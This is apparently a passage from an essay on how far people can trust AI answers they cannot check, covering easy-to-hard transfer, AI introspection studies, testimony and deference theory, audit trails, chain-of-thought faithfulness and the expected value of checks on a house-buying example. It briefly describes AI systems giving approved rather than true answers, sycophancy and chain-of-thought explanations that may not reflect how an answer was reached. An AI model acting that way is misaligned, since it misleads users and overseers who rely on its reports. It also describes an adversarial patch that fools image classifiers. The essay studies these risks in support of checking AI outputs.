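People can also train a system on questions they can check and hope that it will answer harder ones truthfully. In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks* (2024), Hase and colleagues found that models trained on easy questions, some at primary school level, often did almost as well on hard ones as models trained on hard questions. But in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (2025), Kordi and colleagues ranked questions by how thousands of models had performed on them and found that training at one difficulty level often had limited benefit at others.

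In both studies, the researchers knew the answers to the hard questions, so they could measure the transfer. Nobody can do this for questions beyond all human judges. Extending the result to those questions requires assuming, as with Galileo's telescope, that what holds where we can check also holds where we can't. One reason to doubt this assumption is that on easy questions, the true answer and the answer a careful person would accept are usually the same. A system that has learned to give the true answer and one that has learned to give the acceptable answer will both get perfect marks in training, but they may disagree on the hard questions.

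In *Towards Evaluating AI Systems for Moral Status Using Self-Reports* (2023), Ethan Perez and Robert Long proposed using this kind of transfer to learn about AI systems' inner states. A system that says it is in pain may only be imitating the human writing it learned from or repeating what its developers trained it to say. Perez and Long suggested training systems to answer checkable questions about themselves, such as how they would respond to a certain prompt. If this made the systems accurate about new kinds of checkable questions, their reports about consciousness or suffering might deserve more weight. Perez and Long also proposed checking whether the reports stay consistent and match evidence from inside the system.

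Jack Lindsey at Anthropic later ran a check of this kind, reported in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025). He inserted a pattern representing a particular concept into a model's internal activity and asked the model whether it noticed anything unusual. He knew the right answer because he had inserted the pattern, just as Weber's critics knew the energy of the pulses they put into their detectors. The best model detected and named the concept about 20 per cent of the time.

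Nobody knows how to insert pain into an AI system and confirm that the system feels it. A system could report inserted concepts accurately and still describe pain only because people do. Accurate reports about checkable states would make it more plausible that a system has some access to its own workings, but not that it suffers.

### Where a person can check something directly

Many of these aids use one AI system to help judge another. Forethought's *AI for AI for Epistemics* points out that this creates a regress, because people then need a way to make sure errors in the first system shrink instead of growing. Copies of the same model may share its mistakes, so their agreement can be very weak evidence that an answer is right.

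A person can end the regress of checking one AI system with another by testing a claim directly, without relying on either system. If a critic says that a program fails when the input is zero, the judge can run it with zero. The result is just as informative if the critic is unreliable or deceptive. But if the critic says only that an experienced programmer would distrust the code, the judge has two conflicting opinions and no way to test either. Similarly, a clear solution gives a reader evidence about whether it is correct if he can follow each step, but not if he is only told that another model approved it.

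A contradiction between two answers is also evidence, since the person can see it directly. Training on easy questions gives no such evidence about a particular hard answer or an AI system's report of pain. It may make either more likely to be true, but the person has to take that on trust unless something else supports the transfer from easy questions.

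## How much weight should an unchecked AI answer get?

An answer can go unchecked even though people have tested the system that gave it. Suppose the client who buys old houses now shows an AI system photographs of a roof and asks whether it will last ten years. He can't check the reply before he has to decide. If somebody has compared the system's answers about several hundred other roofs with what happened to those roofs, he knows roughly how often it is right. Without such a comparison, he knows as little about the system's reliability as he did about his first adviser's.

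### Testimony or an instrument reading?

*The Inconsistency Critique* (2026) draws on the philosophers Edward Craig and Miranda Fricker to distinguish how people check thermometers from how they check informants. People ask whether a thermometer reads correctly, but when they rely on an informant, they also ask whether the informant is sincere, and they can challenge what the informant says.

A chatbot answers in sentences, as an informant does, but most philosophical theories of testimony don't count its answers as testimony. Freiman (2024), in *AI-Testimony, Conversational AIs, and Our Anthropocentric Theory of Testimony*, attributes this to three requirements: a testifier must intend to tell the hearer something, be responsible for its truth, and be someone the hearer can trust, in the sense that they could betray the hearer as well as disappoint them. Elizabeth Fricker, for example, calls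 automated railway announcements "fake testimony", but she accepts that passengers who learn that the announcements are automated have no less reason to believe them.

Freiman proposes a separate category, "AI-testimony", for statements that a system produces without direct human involvement and that seem to the hearer like a person's. In *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*, Bell (2026) doubts that new definitions help much with questions such as when to rely on AI. He would treat AI systems as if they were human testifiers wherever the comparison is useful, without claiming that they are. His doubt is reasonable, because meeting Freiman's conditions doesn't make a statement more likely to be true.

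The distinction does affect who answers for mistakes. Koskinen (2023) explains in *We have no satisfactory social epistemology of AI-based science* that scientists who use an instrument they don't understand normally trust the people who do. With many AI systems, there is nobody to trust in this way, because even the developers can't fully follow how the system reaches its results. Sparrow et al. (2025) conclude in *The Testimony Gap* that a machine's "assertions" can justify a belief only if one or more people accept responsibility for them.

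That seems too strong. If a system has been right about 950 of 1,000 similar roofs, the client has good evidence about the next one, even if the system's maker accepts no responsibility. But he would be better off if the maker had to pay for bad advice, as the experiment on markets for repairs suggested.

The distinction also affects which tests the client should run. A thermometer gives the same reading whatever the person looking at it hopes to see, but an AI system's answer may depend on how the user asks, especially if its developers trained it on people's approval. The client can test for this without deciding whether the system has motives, by asking about the same roof twice, once as a buyer who loves the house and once as a buyer looking for a reason to withdraw. If the answers conflict, at least one is wrong.

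### Should the answer replace the hearer's own judgement?

Suppose the client judges 70 per cent of roofs correctly on his own and the AI system judges 95 per cent correctly. Some philosophers would tell him to set his own opinion aside. They defend preemption, the view that an authority's verdict should replace a person's own reasons instead of adding to them. *Epistemic Deference to AI* (Lange, 2025) traces the main argument for preemption to Joseph Raz and Linda Zagzebski. On this argument, if an authority is reliably more accurate than someone, that person will be right most often by following the authority.

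The client's figures support this. If his mistakes and the system's are independent, they will disagree about 32 per cent of the roofs, and the system will be right in 89 per cent of those cases. If he keeps his own judgement in a random half of those cases, his accuracy will be 82.5 per cent, instead of the 95 per cent he would get by always following the system.

A client's own opinion is still useful even when the AI system is right 95 per cent of the time. When the two agree, there is a 98 per cent chance that they are right. When they disagree, the system has an 89 per cent chance of being right. A client who ignores his own opinion accepts the same answers as one who weighs both, but he is 95 per cent confident in all of them and doesn't know which deserve more caution.

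A defender of preemption can reply that people are bad at this weighing. A client who wrongly believes he is right 97 per cent of the time will side with himself in every disagreement, and his accuracy will drop to 70 per cent. He would be right much more often if he obeyed the system.

Lange thinks preemption looks especially attractive for AI systems, since some are very accurate in narrow fields and none get tired. But he argues that the usual objections to it also become stronger. An authority may have missed something the hearer knows, and users impressed by an AI system's record may assume it has already considered everything. People who live among bad authorities may find it harder to notice that the authorities are bad if AI systems also choose what they read. A doctor who replaces her own reasoning with an unexplained diagnosis has no medical reasons left for believing it.

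Lange adds that AI systems don't show the hesitation or self-doubt that might warn users of a mistake. Chatbots do sometimes hedge, but too rarely for users to rely on it as a warning.

Lange's alternative is a total-evidence view, on which the system's answer counts as one reason among others, though often a weighty one. A user should withhold or reconsider deference in four situations:

- the question lies outside the field in which people have validated the system;
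- there is evidence of bias or repeated errors;
- a comparably reliable person or system disagrees;
- the user has independent evidence that the system plausibly did not consider.

Otherwise the user should defer, so in practice Lange's user will often do what a preemptionist would. They differ when, for instance, the client finds a water stain newer than the photographs. Lange says the client could tell the system about the stain and ask again, or weigh it himself. Asking again is less useful if the system is sycophantic, meaning it tends to agree with whatever users say, because it might then change its answer for a harmless stain as readily as for a serious one.

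Lange expects few current AI systems to meet his standard for an authority easily. To meet it, a system would need sustained accuracy in its field, continuing checks and some way for users to notice when deference is no longer justified. He thinks some medical imaging systems come close. For most other systems, the client can't weigh the answer properly, because the 95 per cent in this example has to come from someone's record of outcomes.

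### Relying on a process that nobody can follow

Computational reliabilism is the view that such a record can be enough, even if nobody understands how the system works. Koskinen describes how Juan Durán and Nico Formanek developed it in 2018 for computer simulations, many of which perform too many calculations for any person to follow. They argued that scientists may rely on a simulation if they can show that it consistently gives reliable results. The evidence can come from:

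- verification and validation, which test whether the program does what its designers intended and whether its results match the world;
- robustness analysis, which tests whether the results survive changes in the assumptions;
- the record of earlier successes and failures;
- expert knowledge.

Koskinen agrees that this describes how scientists use opaque AI systems, but objects that it leaves out responsibility. Research groups depend on trust between people who can answer for their work, and nobody can take full, informed responsibility for a process that nobody understands. This is a serious problem for an account of how science works, but it doesn't show that the client is wrong to believe a well-tested system. People can also take responsibility for how they tested a system, even if they can't explain each result.

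Koskinen illustrates such testing with an example that raises a more practical worry. Tom Brown and colleagues designed a small, round, brightly coloured patch that anyone could print and place in a scene. When the patch was in view, image classifiers, which label the contents of photographs, reported a toaster almost regardless of what else was in the picture. A classifier with an excellent record on ordinary photographs could still be fooled by the patch.

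Computational reliabilism therefore supports trusting a system only under conditions like those in which it was tested, and opacity makes it hard to tell which conditions those are. Chemists using radiocarbon dating could list the conditions its success depended on and check each one, but the makers of the classifiers couldn't have listed "no brightly coloured patches" because they didn't know the patches mattered.

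### A statement of what would show the answer wrong

Marchal, Chan and colleagues at Google DeepMind and Google Research want developers to make individual answers easier to test. Their paper, *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (2026), lists falsifiability as one of three conditions for a trustworthy AI system, along with proven competence and good habits such as honesty about the limits of its knowledge.

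Marchal and colleagues ask for more than Popper did. They say a system should make claims that could turn out wrong and also be able to provide an audit trail on request, showing the evidence for its conclusion, the tools it used and its criteria for vetting. A user could also ask how much weight the system gave to conflicting evidence and under what conditions its conclusion would no longer hold. They compare this to the methods section of a scientific paper.

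The last item could help the client a great deal, because it can turn a claim about the next ten years into one he can check today. Suppose the system says the roof will last, and he is 80 per cent sure it is right. The system adds that he should reject this conclusion if the timber is damp, so he borrows a moisture meter. Assume that 95 per cent of roofs that will last give a dry reading, as do 40 per cent of those that won't, regardless of what the system said about them. A dry reading raises his confidence from 80 to about 90 per cent, and a damp reading lowers it to 25 per cent.

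A stated condition is useful only if checking it would often reveal a wrong answer. The system could also have said that the roof would last unless a tree fell on it. No tree has fallen on the roof, but that would be almost as likely if the roof were rotten as if it were sound. Olszewski and Sandroni's ignorant expert used the same trick with coin tosses.

### Is a reasoning trail a check?

Many AI systems already write something like an audit trail before they answer. This text, called a chain of thought, looks like step-by-step reasoning and often makes the answers more accurate. But Marchal and colleagues acknowledge that current systems may be generating a plausible explanation for an answer that was already determined.

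Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding*, add that users often don't see even this text. They may see a smaller model's summary of it, or just a label such as "analysing". The paper also cites research in which apparent explanations increased trust although their content was random. Lack and colleagues want to discourage people from asking AI systems for reasons at all.

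That advice goes too far, because a reason can be useful even if it played no part in producing the answer. Suppose the system writes that the roof will last because a builder replaced the beams in 2019, and cites the public record of the work. If the client looks up the record and finds it, he has evidence about the beams, whether the system relied on the record or added it afterwards.

How the system reached its answer matters when the client can't test the reasons it gives, or when those reasons don't settle the question. The system may have guessed from the price of the house, which is a good guide in most districts. If its explanation mentions only beams and tiles, the client won't know to be careful in a district where prices have risen for other reasons. The explanation may also leave out evidence against the answer, and it may be just as convincing when the answer is wrong.

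Still, an explanation that doesn't match the process doesn't prove the answer is wrong. Kahneman and Klein describe nurses who could detect infections before they could explain how.

Citations don't guarantee that a user can check an answer. Karnatak, Van Kleek and Shadbolt (2026), in *Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI*, say users must be able to find out whether a source supports the specific claim and how strongly, why the system selected it, and how to challenge the answer if something is wrong. A reference to a 600-page building survey may be accurate but useless to someone with only an hour. With a page number and the relevant sentence, that person could check the claim in a minute. An explanation is most useful when following it up takes much less work than answering the question from scratch.

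### Do people check?

Islam, Sami and colleagues (2026), in *Checkpoints Are Not Enough*, asked people how far they would trust CoSLR, a system that helps researchers carry out systematic literature reviews, which collect and assess all the relevant studies on a question. AI agents draft the research questions, search terms and final report. To make users check this work, the system requires a person to approve it at set points before it can continue.

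Between October and November 2025, 63 students, researchers and professionals, mostly from software engineering, each tried an AI tool for about 15 minutes. They then rated how much they trusted its summaries and reports without further human checking, from 1 (very low) to 5 (very high). Twenty-two chose 4 or 5, 22 chose 3, and 19 chose 1 or 2. Islam and colleagues conclude that about a third would accept unchecked summaries.

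People who did not describe themselves as researchers gave ratings of 4 or 5 more often (43.5 per cent) than those who did (30 per cent), but with so few people this difference could easily be chance. People who trusted the unchecked output more also tended to expect greater time savings. Nobody completed a full review, so these savings were guesses, and the link may only show that some people view AI favourably in general.

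The study recorded what people said, not whether they checked anything. It also didn't compare their trust with the accuracy of the summaries, so it can't show that 22 people trusted the system too much. But it gives a reason to doubt that an approval button makes users check, since they can press it without reading anything. Islam and colleagues suggest making people open a cited source or confirm particular claims at the stages where a mistake would do the most harm.

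Other figures on reliance also need careful interpretation. Lack and colleagues report that fewer than 1 per cent of people click through from Google's AI summaries to check them against the source. But many of these people were probably searching for trivial matters, and some may have checked elsewhere. Karnatak and colleagues point out that a person who accepts only correct answers may do so for good or bad reasons. One user may have examined the evidence, while another liked the confident wording and was lucky. To tell them apart, researchers would have to see how each responds to a confident but wrong answer.

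### What is a check worth?

How much checking makes sense depends on what a mistake costs. Suppose the client gains 10 if he buys a house because the system says its roof will last and it does, and loses 90 if it doesn't. If he walks away, he gains and loses nothing. When the chance that the system is right is p, his expected gain from buying is

10p − 90(1 − p) = 100p − 90

This is positive only if p is above 0.9. In general, his confidence must exceed the possible loss divided by the sum of the possible loss and the possible gain.

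The buyer can consult two systems. Nobody has audited the first, and he expects 80 per cent of its favourable answers to be right. An audit of the second found that 95 per cent of its favourable answers are right. If he bought a hundred houses that the first system favoured, he would expect to gain 800 and lose 1,800. With the second, he would expect to gain 950 and lose 450. So he should act on the second system's answers and ignore the first's, even though any given favourable answer from the first is probably right.

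The next table shows his expected gain per favourable answer if he makes the best decision each time, before subtracting the price of any check. The moisture test is the one described above, and a perfect check always reveals whether the roof will last.

| System | No check | Moisture test first | Perfect check first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaudited, expected to be right 80 per cent of the time | 0 | 0.4 | 8 |
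| Audited, right 95 per cent of the time | 5 | 7.2 | 9.5 |

A perfect check is worth 8 with the unaudited system but only 4.5 with the audited one, because the audited one makes fewer mistakes. If the check costs 6, he should pay for it before acting on the unaudited system's advice, but not before acting on the audited system's. The moisture test, however, is worth more with the audited system. With the unaudited one, a pass barely raises his confidence above 90 per cent, so he gains almost nothing by buying.

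He could also audit the first system instead of checking each house. For a single purchase, it makes no difference whether he knows that the system is right 80 per cent of the time or only expects it to be. But if he is unsure of its accuracy, an audit may change whether he uses it. Suppose there is a two-thirds chance that it is right 95 per cent of the time and a one-third chance that it is right only half the time, which averages 80 per cent. If he learned from an audit that the accuracy was 95 per cent, he would use the system and gain 5 per favourable answer. If he learned that it was 50 per cent, he would ignore the system. The audit would therefore be worth about 3.3 for every later answer, or 333 over a hundred.

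Even checking ten favourable answers would give him most of this. If he uses the system only when at least nine are right, he can expect about 2.9 per later answer. Such a small sample works because the two possible accuracy rates are so far apart. A system that is right 85 per cent of the time is not good enough for these purchases, but it would still get at least nine out of ten right more than half the time. He would need a much larger sample to rule it out.

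### Acting on an answer nobody has checked

These figures suggest that the client should decide how confident he needs to be to act on an answer before he looks at it. If a wrong answer cost him only 10, he would need to be just over 50 per cent confident, and the unaudited system would earn him 6 on average. Someone can therefore reasonably use a system for a recipe or a first draft even if nobody should rely on it when buying a house.

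He should then ask whether the system's record covers his question. The record should come from a sample that the developer didn't choose, on the same kind of question, and from the same version of the system. Suppose a new version has replaced the audited one, and he thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that it is just as good and a 20 per cent chance that it is right only 60 per cent of the time. He should expect 88 per cent accuracy, which is no longer enough.

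His own opinion can help him decide which answers to check. If he is right about 70 per cent of roofs and agrees with the audited system, he can buy. If he disagrees, his confidence in its answer falls to 89 per cent, just below what he needs, so a check could easily change his decision. He should check something he can observe himself, such as the moisture of the timber, rather than ask the system for another explanation.

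An AI answer that isn't good enough to act on may still help a buyer choose which houses to check. Suppose half of all the houses for sale have sound roofs and a perfect check costs 6. If he checks houses at random and buys the sound ones, he loses 1 per check on average, but if he checks only the houses that the unaudited system recommends, he gains 2.
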